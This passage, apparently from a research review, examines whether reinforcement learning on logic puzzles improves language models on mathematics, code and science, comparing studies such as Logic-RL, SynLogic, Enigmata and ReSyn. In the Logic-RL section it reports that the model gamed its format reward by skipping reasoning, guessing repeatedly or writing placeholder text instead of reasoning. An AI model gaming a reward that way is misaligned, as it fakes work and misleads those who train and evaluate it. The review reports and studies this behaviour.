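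A new ability on puzzles may not extend far beyond them. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a model to work backwards from a function's output to its inputs. It reached about 90% accuracy on familiar kinds of problems, usually by step-by-step deduction. On the hardest variants, it often listed possibilities instead, and accuracy fell as low as 6%.

A rise in pass@1 on mathematics after puzzle training is useful even if pass@k doesn't change, because most users ask only once. To show that the model has gained new abilities, an experiment must find a rise in pass@k at large k. Using a large k also helps rule out better answer formatting as the cause of the gain, since a base model that rarely boxes its answers will usually do so at least once in 256 tries.

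### Controls for a convincing study

- Training data with no mathematics or arithmetic puzzles, or a matching run with the same mathematics and no puzzles.
- Runs on the same puzzles with random rewards.
- At least two families of base model.
- Scores before training, after imitation and after RLVR, and ideally a model that imitated the same teacher on unrelated tasks.
- The same token limit and scoring program for every model, with a prompt that suits the base model.
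- Several hundred mathematics questions that are newer than the base model's training data or freshly generated.
- Several training runs per method, reported as an average and a spread.
- Pass@1 and pass@k at a large k, with counts of the problems gained and lost, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends.

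## Does puzzle training improve mathematics, science and code?

Small models that train only on puzzles usually score higher on mathematics tests afterwards. Adding puzzles to a run that already includes mathematics changes the mathematics score much less, typically by under two points. The evidence on science and programming comes only from such mixed runs, and the gains are also small. None of the studies below repeated its puzzle training with random rewards, so they can't show how much of a gain came from learning to solve the puzzles.

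### Knights and Knaves alone

Logic-RL (February 2025) has the cleanest training data, because Knights and Knaves puzzles contain no arithmetic. Xie, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a general-purpose chat model, on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders. A response earned 1 point for the right format and lost 1 for the wrong one. A correct answer added 2 points, a wrong one subtracted 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one subtracted 2. In early runs the model skipped its reasoning, guessed repeatedly or wrote "thinking process here" instead of its reasoning, so the team tightened the format rules.

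Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight islanders rose from 19% to 89%. With eight islanders, a size the model never trained on, it rose from 1% to 67%. To test for memorization, the team changed one islander's statement or reordered the statements in training puzzles, then measured the share of puzzles that the model could solve only in their original form. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new puzzles with little or no rise in that share. When the model instead imitated its own shortest correct solutions, the share rose quickly and accuracy on new puzzles improved only slightly.

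Xie and colleagues report the Logic-RL model's mathematics gains in relative terms: 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024, and 38% on the 2022 and 2023 AMC, an easier competition in the same series. A 125% gain could mean a rise from 2% to 4.5% or from 20% to 45%. Four years of AIME contain 120 problems, so if the model answered each one once, only a few counts of correct answers fit: 4 rising to 9, 8 to 18, 12 to 27, and so on. For the closely related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues measured 6.3% on AIME 2024, and He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, measured 9.8%. Those scores suggest that the Logic-RL model started with 8 or 12 correct answers, so it probably gained 8 to 13 percentage points.

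The AMC estimate is rougher. The related model scored 52.5% on the 2023 problems, and a 38% rise from there would add 20 points.

Gains of this size are unlikely to be luck, but the experiment doesn't show what caused them. The model's responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, so it may have done better because it worked longer on each problem. Xie and colleagues doubt that length is the cause. One of their runs improved while its responses got slightly shorter, and another produced longer responses without improving. Those two runs also differed in their settings and puzzle difficulty, so they don't establish whether length caused the gains.

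### SynLogic without mathematics

For *SynLogic*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the 16,000 easy puzzles and Qwen2.5-32B-Base on the 33,000 hard ones. Each puzzle got 16 rollouts, and a rollout received a reward of 1 only if its format and answer were both correct. The data contained no ordinary mathematics problems, but at least six of the 27 puzzle types in the easy set use arithmetic, including cryptarithms and a Sudoku variant with sums.

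The smaller model's scores rose from 0.3% to 10.0% on AIME 2024, from 30.0% to 55.0% on AMC 2023 and from 64.6% to 71.8% on MATH-500. The larger model's scores rose from 4.5% to 19.6% on AIME 2024, from 45.0% to 57.5% on AMC 2023 and from 68.6% to 82.0% on MATH-500.

These gains are large partly because both models started as base models, which lose many points just from the way they answer. On KOR-Bench, a test of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 11.6% and the Instruct version scored 38.6%.

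The Instruct versions are therefore a fairer comparison. After puzzle training, the 7B model scored 10.0% on AIME, against 6.3% for its Instruct counterpart. It got one more question right on the 40-question AMC set and 23 fewer on MATH-500. The 32B model scored 19.6% on AIME, against 10.0% for its counterpart, tied on AMC and got one fewer question right on MATH-500. So puzzles alone brought the base models roughly level with the Instruct models, and ahead of them on AIME, the hardest test.

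A 32B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6% on the same AIME, so 19.6% is far below what a model of this size can reach.

### SynLogic mixed with mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues also tested what puzzles add to mathematics training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 17,000 mathematics problems and another on 17,000 mathematics problems plus about 17,000 easy puzzles. After the same number of training steps, the two copies averaged about the same on the three mathematics tests, but the copy trained with puzzles scored nearly 10 points higher on KOR-Bench.

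Liu and colleagues call the mixed training more efficient because by then it had used only about half as many mathematics problems, but it didn't save computing time. The mixed run needs about twice as many steps to get through as many mathematics problems as the other run, so its higher score at that point may come from the extra training. The result matters most to developers who are short of good mathematics problems but have computing to spare. A second pair of runs, with 9,000 programming problems in place of the mathematics, gave a similar result.

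The larger comparison used Qwen2.5-32B-Base. One run had 35,000 mathematics problems and 9,000 programming problems, the other added 17,000 puzzles, and both ran for the same number of steps:

- On AIME 2024, the run with puzzles scored 35.8% and the run without them 34.5%, a difference of three answers out of 240.
- On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores were 40.7% and 39.5%.
- On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, they were 57.5% and 55.2%, a difference of four or five questions.

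With one run of each kind, differences this small could easily be chance. The scores do show that puzzles could make up more than a quarter of the training problems without hurting mathematics, science or code. They also improved general reasoning, raising the BBEH score from 18.5% to 28.6%.

In the 32B runs, training on puzzles alone raised the AIME 2024 score from 4.5% to 19.6%, while training on mathematics and programming raised it from 4.5% to 34.5%. The gain from puzzles was roughly half as large, although the runs may have differed in length.

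### Enigmata and a much larger model

*Enigmata* describes two experiments that are easy to confuse. In the first, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct learned by imitation from DeepSeek-R1's correct puzzle solutions and an equal number of its mathematics solutions. It then had 370 steps of reinforcement learning on equal parts puzzles and old AIME problems, with a checker marking each puzzle answer right or wrong.

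The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.6% to 62.0% after imitation, then fell to 60.6% after reinforcement learning. Its score on the collection's own puzzle test rose from 12.6% to 46.6% and then to 62.6% over the same stages. Reinforcement learning made the model much better at puzzles but did not improve its mathematics. The mathematics gain came from imitating a strong teacher, partly on mathematics problems. *Enigmata* acknowledges that puzzle training did not improve general reasoning at this model size.

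The second experiment used the large model behind Seed1.5-Thinking. It has 200 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token. The team repeated the model's reinforcement learning with 20,000 Enigmata puzzles added to the data. Scores rose from 86.7% to 87.5% on AIME 2024, from 74.0% to 75.9% on AIME 2025, from 77.3% to 78.1% on GPQA Diamond, and from 48.0% to 48.4% on BeyondAIME, ByteDance's set of harder problems.

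The "free lunch" mentioned earlier is very small. The biggest gain, on AIME 2025, is about half a problem. All four scores rose, which is slightly more persuasive than one rise would be, but if the puzzles had no effect, this would still happen about one time in 16, or more often if the scores tend to move together. The original Seed1.5-Thinking had also trained on about 10,000 puzzles, so the experiment compares training on many puzzles with training on fewer, and the first 10,000 may have produced most of the benefit.

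Other runs in the same paper show how much these scores can change for unrelated reasons. One comparison on the 32B model varied only the proportions of easy, medium and hard puzzles. The model scored 56.6% on AIME 2024 with equal shares and 48.0% with mostly medium puzzles.

The collection also had faults in three of its 36 tasks. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the crosswords, which a program had assembled with made-up filler letters. The checkers for Light Up, a puzzle about placing lamps, and for a navigation task accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid. With so few tasks affected, the faults probably had little effect on the mathematics scores.

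### Environments written by a language model

He and colleagues wanted far more variety than people can program by hand, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the generators and checkers. Their system, ReSyn, works in four steps:

1. Claude receives about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and writes eight small programs for each. Every program can make puzzles at a chosen difficulty, put them into words and check an answer.
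2. Claude reviews the code and sample questions. It revises a faulty program once and discards it if it fails again.
3. The surviving programs generate puzzles at five levels of difficulty.
4. Claude attempts the puzzles, and the team keeps a program only if Claude's success rate falls significantly as the difficulty rises.

This left 418 programs, which produced 16,000 training puzzles. In one puzzle, the model must find the path across a grid of numbers with the lowest total, and the checker computes that total itself. As in SynLogic, a response earned 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 otherwise.

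He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles for 400 steps. They chose an Instruct model partly to avoid mistaking better formatting for better reasoning. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, cutting errors by about half. The test has more than 1,300 problems, so chance can't explain the gain. On AIME 2024, averaged over 128 answers per problem, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 14.0%, a gain of a little over one problem out of 30.

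The training data included some mathematics, since the keywords include "number theory", "geometry" and "linear programming". To check for overlap, He and colleagues had Claude write a short caption for each problem and measured how similar the captions were. The average similarity between a GSM8K problem and a ReSyn puzzle was 0.36, and the closest 1% of pairs reached only about 0.58. In a separate comparison of puzzles, descriptions of essentially the same task usually scored 0.8 or more. This is decent evidence that ReSyn contains no close copies of GSM8K problems. The puzzles could still give practice in the same skills, because two problems can need the same arithmetic and have very different captions. He and colleagues didn't run this check on AIME, arguing that its problems are too different for accidental overlap.

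Part of the improvement may also come from the model depending less on worked examples in the prompt. On BBH, the collection of varied reasoning tasks, ReSyn training raised accuracy from 65.9% to 75.2% when the prompt contained no examples. With three examples, the original model scored 70.4% and the trained one 73.2%, so the gap fell from 9.3 points to 2.8. ReSyn doesn't report the same comparison for GSM8K.

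BBH scores also depend heavily on how the scoring program reads answers. He and colleagues found that the SynLogic tests had underestimated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because the program missed answers that were worded slightly differently. Using their score for that model reduces SynLogic-7B's lead on BBH from 3.8 points to 0.6, though the lead would be larger if the same fault also lowered SynLogic-7B's score.

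The team tested two parts of its method separately. In the first test, it replaced the written checkers with other sources of correct answers:

| Source of the reward | BBH (%) | BBEH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No puzzle training | 65.9 | 11.2 |
| Claude's own written answers | 68.8 | 14.3 |
| Answers computed by Claude's code | 74.9 | 14.2 |
| Checkers written by Claude | 75.2 | 14.6 |

Running code clearly helped on BBH, probably because it is less error-prone than Claude's written reasoning. Checking an answer was hardly better than computing one, and on BBEH all three methods did about equally well.

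The second test kept the total at about 16,000 puzzles and varied the number of programs that generated them. BBH accuracy was 75.2% with 400 programs, 69.9% with 100 and 71.2% with 25. He et al. conclude that variety matters, but 25 programs did better than 100, so the particular programs drawn may have mattered as much as their number. Neither test included mathematics, so it isn't known whether variety also causes the gain on GSM8K.

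### Newer models and agent tasks

The most recent result comes from *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026), which trained a much stronger starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, to solve logic puzzles by writing programs for solvers such as Z3. The model first imitated 1,260 examples with working solver code, some of them counting and integer-programming problems. It then practised on 1,575 puzzles in which it had to decide whether a list of conditions could all hold at once. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost slightly more than 1. The model could earn another point if its program expressed the same logical formula as the puzzle, and 0.1 each for a readable answer and for code that ran on the required solver.

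The model's accuracy on the Enigmata puzzles, which weren't in its training, rose from 33.9% to 59.9%. On AIME 2025, its correct answers rose from 208 to 212 out of 240 (86.7% to 88.3%). Both versions solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once in eight attempts, so the training didn't extend the range of problems the model could solve. Sun and Meel describe the mathematics gain as limited. The training mainly taught the model to translate puzzles into solver code, and few AIME problems call for that.

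Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, tested transfer to agent tasks, in which a model acts over many turns. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Minesweeper and two planning games, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Rush Hour (sliding cars out of the way). A solver works out N, the smallest number of moves still needed to win, and the credit for a move is

$$N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}$$

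A move earns 1 if it brings the win one step closer and 0 if it achieves nothing. If it makes the board unsolvable, it loses one point for each step that was left. The trainer compresses the extreme values and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, so the model gets credit for good moves even in games it loses.

Wang and colleagues report that the skills transferred without further training to ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In both the games and these tasks, the model picks one action at a time and sees what happens, so they are more alike than a logic puzzle and a mathematics competition. Two of the three games are planning problems, so the result provides little evidence about constraint-satisfaction puzzles in particular.

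Training on multi-step games can also go wrong before transfer becomes an issue. In Pang and Wang's experiment with Sokoban, a model trained on the ordinary game got worse. Training went better when half the puzzles used a slightly smaller board and had to be solved within two moves of the shortest solution.

### The results side by side

The first score in each row comes from the model before training, except in the last two rows, where it comes from the same training without the added puzzles.

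| Study and starting model | Puzzles | Mathematics in the training data? | Scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Under 5,000, one kind | No | AIME 2021–2024: about 7–10 → 15–23 (estimate) |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16,000, 27 kinds | Only arithmetic puzzles | AIME 2024: 0.3 → 10.0; AMC 2023: 30.0 → 55.0; MATH-500: 64.6 → 71.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 33,000, 35 kinds | Only arithmetic puzzles | AIME 2024: 4.5 → 19.6; AMC 2023: 45.0 → 57.5; MATH-500: 68.6 → 82.0 |
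| He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16,000, 418 kinds | Some mathematical topics | GSM8K: 82.3 → 91.4; AIME 2024: 9.8 → 14.0 |
| Sun and Meel, Qwen3.5-9B | 1,260 worked examples, then 1,575 puzzles | Some counting and integer problems | AIME 2025: 86.7 → 88.3 |
| *Enigmata*, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 36 kinds, plus ARC-AGI | Yes, about half | AIME 2024: 16.6 → 62.0 after imitation → 60.6 after RLVR |
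| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 17,000 added | Yes, in both runs | AIME 2024: 34.5 → 35.8; LiveCodeBench: 39.5 → 40.7; GPQA Diamond: 55.2 → 57.5 |
| *Enigmata*, Seed1.5-Thinking's base model | 20,000 added | Yes, in both runs | AIME 2024: 86.7 → 87.5; AIME 2025: 74.0 → 75.9; BeyondAIME: 48.0 → 48.4; GPQA Diamond: 77.3 → 78.1 |

None of the models trained without ordinary mathematics problems were tested on science or programming. For those subjects, the table shows two small gains on GPQA Diamond and one on LiveCodeBench, all from mixed training. Every model trained without ordinary mathematics problems was a Qwen model. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence, because Qwen2.5 models are the ones that improved at mathematics even with useless rewards.

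### Do the gains shrink for stronger models?

After training that included puzzles, the models that started lowest on AIME gained the most. Those that started below 5% gained 10 to 15 points, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 4, and those that started above 70% gained less than 2. This may not mean that puzzles help stronger models less, because the strongest models had the least room to improve and Seed1.5-Thinking's training run already included a lot of mathematics.

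Larger size alone doesn't seem to reduce a model's gain from puzzle training. Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of base model with nearly the same method, and the smaller gained an average of 14.0 points across the three mathematics tests, while the larger gained 13.7. A model with a high starting score can also make a sizeable gain. Qwen3-8B scored 75.2% on AIME 2024 before training on UltraLogic's easy problems and gained 6.5 points from them.

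*Enigmata* suggests that larger models benefit more, because general gains appeared in the 200-billion-parameter model and not in the 32-billion one. The two experiments can't establish that, because they used different comparisons. The larger model was compared with a matching run without the added puzzles, while the smaller one was compared only with itself before reinforcement learning.

The gains compare differently when measured by the share of errors removed instead of points. Sun and Meel's model went from 32 wrong answers to 28, about 12% fewer, while ReSyn's 4.2-point gain on AIME removed only about 5% of the errors. However, a difference of four answers is too small to support a conclusion. A model that already scores 86.7% on AIME has only about four of the 30 problems left to solve, so the test can no longer show much improvement. Seed1.5-Thinking had far more room to improve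 on BeyondAIME, where the extra puzzles added 0.4 points.

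## Which puzzle types transfer, and to what?

Many kinds of puzzle training raise mathematics scores, but a model usually gets much better at a particular puzzle only by practising that puzzle. Transfer seems to depend more on the test than on the training puzzle, and no ranking of puzzle types clearly holds across models.

Each comparison below comes from one team that trained the same model on different puzzles or subjects. Results from separate projects can't show which puzzle is best, because the projects also differ in their models, amounts of data and scoring programs.

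### From puzzles to mathematics

Stojanovski and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four categories of Reasoning Gym tasks and tested them on other categories. The table gives the untrained model's accuracy in percent, then the change in percentage points after each kind of training. A dash means they report no result. "Cognition" is roughly pattern recognition, and ARC is the test of abstract visual patterns.

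| Test | Untrained | Algebra training | Algorithmic training | Logic training | Games training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
| Algorithmic | 13.5 | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |
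| ARC | 6.5 | −2.3 | – | – | −2.2 |

Training on games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model hardly learned the games. Its training reward levelled off early, and its accuracy on a game outside the training set rose only from 0% to 3.3%, or about five correct answers in 150. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that skill at satisfying constraints carried over to algebra, but the model had gained little of that skill. A simpler explanation is that it learned to format its answers properly, which the training also rewarded and which doesn't require solving any games. The experiment didn't separate the effect of formatting from that of constraint-solving skill.

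There are also no results for logic training on algebra, arithmetic or geometry, so the table can't show whether logic puzzles help with mathematics.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, tested that directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 Knights and Knaves puzzles, 2,400 easy logic grids from the Logic Puzzle Baron collection, or both. They trained other copies on Countdown, ordinary mathematics problems or programming. Each cell below gives the base model's score in percent, then the Instruct model's. "Code" is the average of HumanEval and MBPP, two tests of writing short programs.

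| Training data | MATH-500 | Code | Knights and Knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 / 69.0 | 67.5 / 72.9 | 17.9 / 10.1 | 0.3 / 31.5 |
| Knights and Knaves | 68.4 / 73.2 | 56.1 / 68.6 | 94.3 / 99.1 | 30.7 / 17.9 |
| Logic grids | 69.0 / 69.4 | 68.0 / 67.3 | 16.6 / 14.0 | 34.6 / 36.2 |
| Both puzzle sets | 67.6 / 72.4 | 71.4 / 71.3 | 89.3 / 83.3 | 34.7 / 36.6 |
| Countdown | 67.2 / 72.4 | 29.6 / 70.5 | 21.4 / 24.3 | 21.1 / 29.4 |
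| Mathematics problems | 76.0 / 72.6 | 60.6 / 65.8 | 26.7 / 25.0 | 21.5 / 29.7 |
| Programming problems | 50.8 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 76.3 | 13.9 / 17.6 | 31.2 / 32.1 |

Training on Knights and Knaves raised the MATH-500 score of both models. For the Instruct model, it worked about as well as training on ordinary mathematics problems, scoring 0.6 points (three questions) higher. For the base model, the mathematics problems were clearly better. Three very different puzzle sets each raised the base model's score by 11 to 13 points, which suggests that much of the gain came from something they had in common, such as practice at giving a readable final answer.

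The AIME results are too unstable to add much evidence. Li and colleagues report that the base model scored 20.0% after Knights and Knaves training in one table and 10.0% in another, with the same prompt template. The untrained model scored 10.0%. Scores in these experiments also depend heavily on the template. After the same puzzle training, the Instruct model scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the template it had trained on and 1.8% with the usual Qwen template.

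The two puzzle sets differed in size and reward as well as type. There were more than twice as many Knights and Knaves puzzles as logic grids. Knights and Knaves solutions earned a binary reward, while logic grid solutions earned partial credit, measured against answers from DeepSeek-R1 that could be wrong.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it on 5,000 examples from one field at a time. Its MATH-500 score rose from about 40% to 66.3% with mathematics, 62.6% with science, 60.6% with Knights and Knaves and 58.4% with the *Enigmata* puzzles. Even the least helpful field produced most of the gain that mathematics did. Elsewhere in the paper, a model trained only on mathematics scores 82.8% on the same test. If the training was the same, the evaluation settings made more difference than the choice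 of field.

Puzzles were less useful when combined with mathematics training. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and then on *Enigmata*, its MATH-500 score was 4.0 points lower than with mathematics alone. The reverse order lowered it by 3.1 points. Knights and Knaves changed the score by less than a point in either order. When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics and puzzles together, their mathematics average rose only from 47.5% to 49.7%, and Countdown makes up a third of that average.

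### Seven puzzles, one mathematics table

The most detailed comparison of puzzle types is *LogicPuzzleRL*, by Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025). They trained a separate copy of a model on each of seven puzzles and an eighth copy on all seven. They don't name the starting model. The puzzles include Nonograms, in which the solver shades cells to match the run lengths given for each row and column, and a graph puzzle, in which the model decides whether every point in a network connects to the rest.

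The table gives their mathematics scores in percent. Gaokao is China's university entrance examination. The last column, calculated from the scores and test sizes, shows how many more of the 7,427 questions each model got right than the untrained model did.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2024 | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Minerva | Average | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
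| None | 13.3 | 47.5 | 33.0 | 92.3 | 66.3 | 32.6 | 26.5 | 44.5 | – |
| Sudoku | 10.0 | 52.5 | 38.5 | 91.6 | 66.3 | 31.1 | 24.3 | 44.9 | −22 |
| Nonogram | 10.0 | 62.5 | 44.0 | 92.3 | 66.4 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 46.8 | −15 |
| Cryptarithm | 13.3 | 57.5 | 30.8 | 92.9 | 66.8 | 31.1 | 22.4 | 45.0 | +12 |
| Magic Square | 16.7 | 52.5 | 35.2 | 92.0 | 67.3 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 45.2 | +23 |
| Zebra | 10.0 | 52.5 | 31.9 | 91.6 | 66.0 | 32.1 | 23.5 | 44.0 | −37 |
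| Graph | 13.3 | 55.0 | 31.9 | 92.5 | 66.6 | 32.6 | 25.0 | 45.3 | +11 |
| Knights and Knaves | 20.0 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 92.1 | 66.5 | 31.4 | 23.2 | 45.7 | −4 |
| All seven | 20.0 | 55.0 | 47.3 | 91.6 | 67.3 | 31.9 | 24.3 | 48.2 | +43 |

Wong and colleagues rank the puzzles by the trained model's average score across the seven tests. Nonogram gives the highest average of any single puzzle, and only Zebra gives one below the untrained model's. But AIME, AMC and Gaokao count for three-sevenths of the average, though they have only 161 questions between them, about 2% of the total. These three tests account for all the gains, since every trained model averaged slightly below the untrained one on the other four.

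Counting every question equally changes the order. Nonogram drops to fifth of the seven single puzzles, and Magic Square and Cryptarithm, which both involve arithmetic, rank highest. This count is biased too, because MATH supplies two-thirds of the questions. The differences are also small enough to be luck. If two equally good models disagreed on one question in ten, their total correct answers would typically differ by about 27. Even the gain of 43 from training on all seven puzzles together isn't far above that.

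### From puzzles to code and science

Li and colleagues found that training on puzzles mostly did not improve programming. Training on Knights and Knaves lowered the code score by 11.4 points for the base model and 4.3 for the Instruct model. They report a larger loss for the Instruct model, but they give the average of its two test scores as 62.6% when it is actually 68.6%. Training on both puzzle sets raised the base model's score by 3.9 points and lowered the Instruct model's by 1.6.

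Code scores fell most when the training data included no programming. The base model's score dropped to 44.9% after training on mathematics and puzzles. After training on programming and puzzles, it scored 74.9%, about one point higher than after training on programming alone.

Cheng and colleagues report a more favourable result, with performance in mathematics, code and science all improving after training on other domains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base and its 32B version on 3,000 examples from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's output) and questions about tables. The logic set mixed zebra puzzles, ordering puzzles, graph searches and abstract visual patterns. The gains from other domains were much larger on easier tests such as MATH-500 and HumanEval than on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

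Training length may explain part of the disagreement over code. Li and colleagues trained for 25 passes over their puzzles, which gave the model more opportunity to lose other skills. Cheng and colleagues tested each model every ten steps and kept the version with the best average across 13 tasks, so they could discard a version whose programming performance had collapsed.

Yang and colleagues tested science with GPQA, which has four choices per question. Training on *Enigmata* raised the score from 10.7% to 29.2%, and training on Knights and Knaves raised it from 8.1% to 21.5%. Guessing should score 25%, so the low starting scores suggest that the scoring program couldn't parse many answers, and the model may have learned mainly to state its choice in a form the program could parse. Only training on science, which raised the score to 36.9%, took it well above guessing.

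### From one puzzle to another

A model that learns to solve one type of logic puzzle can remain poor at another. Li and colleagues' base model solved 94.3% of Knights and Knaves puzzles after training on them, but only 16.6% when trained on logic grids (zebra puzzles) instead, slightly below its score before training. Training the Instruct model on Knights and Knaves lowered its zebra score from 31.5% to 17.9%.

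Training on Knights and Knaves puzzles raised the base model's zebra puzzle score from 0.3% to 30.7%, but training on programming problems raised it to 31.2%. The most likely explanation is that the base model had been giving answers that the scorer couldn't parse.

Yang and colleagues also found little transfer to puzzles. Training on mathematics, science or Knights and Knaves raised the *Enigmata* score from 2–3% to 4–6%, while training on *Enigmata* itself raised it to 29.0%. Training on *Enigmata* raised accuracy on Knights and Knaves from 20.1% to 32.9%, compared with 97.7% after training on Knights and Knaves itself.

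Cheng and colleagues conclude that logic, simulation and tables need their own training data. They suggest that Qwen saw a lot of mathematics, code and science before reinforcement learning, so almost any later training can bring those skills out, but that it saw fewer puzzles and so has to learn them. Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. This would fit the finding that training with useless rewards can improve mathematics, but neither team measured how much of each subject the models had seen.

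Cheng and colleagues' pass@k results give the explanation some support. Their 7B model, trained on all six domains, no longer outperformed its base model on AIME when each had 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, the trained models of both sizes solved puzzles that their base models couldn't solve even with many attempts.

Answer format may still explain some of the gap on puzzles. Cheng and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained on mathematics, and its 7B version scored 1.0% on zebra puzzles. The test gave credit for partly correct grids. With ten houses, a random arrangement would put about a tenth of the values in the right place, so a score near 1% probably means that most answers were unreadable or unfinished.

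Training a model on several puzzles together sometimes improves its performance on individual ones. Wong and colleagues compared training on one puzzle at a time with training on all seven. Single-puzzle training worked better for Cryptarithm, Magic Square, and Knights and Knaves, while combined training worked better for Graph, Sudoku, and Zebra. The researchers suggest that the first three depend on specialized tricks and the others on general elimination and consistency checks. The combined run drew on all seven datasets, so it may have had more data as well as more variety.

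*PuzzleCraft* provides a clearer comparison for visual puzzles, though these are not constraint-satisfaction puzzles in the usual sense. Its three tasks are putting a picture's tiles in order (Jigsaw), choosing its missing patch (PatchFit) and working out how far it has been rotated (Rotation). The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the last column shows its average score on nine image tests.

| Training | Jigsaw | PatchFit | Rotation | Image tests |
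|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 21.2 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| Jigsaw | 36.7 | 21.7 | 33.9 | 67.8 |
| PatchFit | 17.9 | 62.6 | 51.8 | 64.8 |
| Rotation | 25.6 | 20.9 | 70.8 | 67.2 |
| Mixture | 36.8 | 48.6 | 83.2 | 67.0 |

Training on one of the three puzzles did not improve performance on any other, and training on Jigsaw lowered the Rotation score by 19 points. Training on a mixture of puzzles improved all three scores, with 40,000 puzzles in total compared with about 83,000 in each single-puzzle run. The mixture included 10,000 Rotation puzzles, yet it produced a higher Rotation score than training on about 83,000 Rotation puzzles alone.

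A large gain on a puzzle doesn't predict a large gain elsewhere. PatchFit training nearly tripled the PatchFit score but didn't improve scores on the image tests. Jigsaw training raised the Jigsaw score much less but helped most on the image tests. But much of that help depended on asking the model to write out its reasoning. On six of the tests, the Jigsaw model led the untrained one by 2.8 points with such a prompt and by 0.3 without it. The untrained model did better when it answered directly, so the training may largely have offset the harm from the reasoning prompt.

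### The findings in one grid

The grid below shows results by type of training puzzle and target task. "Agree" means that at least two studies found results in the same direction, and "conflict" means that the direction differs between studies or models. Each of the other filled cells is based on one study. "Number puzzles" are Countdown, Cryptarithm and Magic Square. "Puzzle collections" are *Enigmata* and the games in Reasoning Gym.

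| Training puzzles | Mathematics | Code | Science | Other puzzles and patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | Agree: up in two studies, unclear in a third | Down | Unclear, near guessing | Conflict |
| Logic grids | Conflict | Flat or down | Empty | Little change |
| Number puzzles | Conflict: up in one study, nearly flat in another | Down | Empty | Conflict |
| Sudoku | Nearly flat | Empty | Empty | Empty |
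| Nonogram | Unclear | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Mixed logic tasks | Up, mostly on easier tests | Up, mostly on easier tests | Up | Up on patterns and graphs, flat on games |
| Puzzle collections | Agree: up | Empty | Unclear, near guessing | Agree: up on some tasks |
| Visual puzzles | Depends on the puzzle | Empty | Empty | Flat or down |

Eleven of the 32 cells are empty, including three of the four for Sudoku. Most of the filled cells outside the mathematics column depend on one study of one or two Qwen models.

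### Do shared operations or difficulty explain the pattern?

One proposed explanation is that a puzzle helps when it uses the same operations as the target task. Wong and colleagues argue that Cryptarithm trains the symbol handling needed for algebra, and that Nonogram's rows and columns help with geometry. They also credit Kakuro, a number crossword that isn't among their seven puzzles, which makes the explanation less convincing.

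Li and colleagues' results suggest that shared operations are not the main cause of transfer. Both of their models scored about one point higher on MATH-500 after training on Knights and Knaves, which contains no numbers, than after training on Countdown, which uses arithmetic. Zebra and Knights and Knaves puzzles both require the solver to combine clues and reject contradictions, yet training on one often does little to improve performance on the other.

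There is better evidence that closely related tasks share operations. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) describes experiments in an artificial network of facts, where the researchers controlled what the model saw before and during reinforcement learning. Performance on deduction (working out what follows from the facts) and abduction (working back from an observation to its explanation) tended to move together. Likewise, performance on finding a rule from examples tended to move with performance on completing analogies. However, abduction got worse on problems outside the range covered in training. These results describe transfer between artificial logic tasks, which may be much easier than transfer from Sudoku to algebra.

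Difficulty affects transfer too, but findings differ on how. Cheng and colleagues found that training on other domains improves scores most on easier tests. Wong and colleagues found that scores rose most on problems of medium difficulty, and stayed flat or fell slightly on easy and very hard ones. Their model already scored 92% on GSM8K, so it had little room to improve on easy problems.

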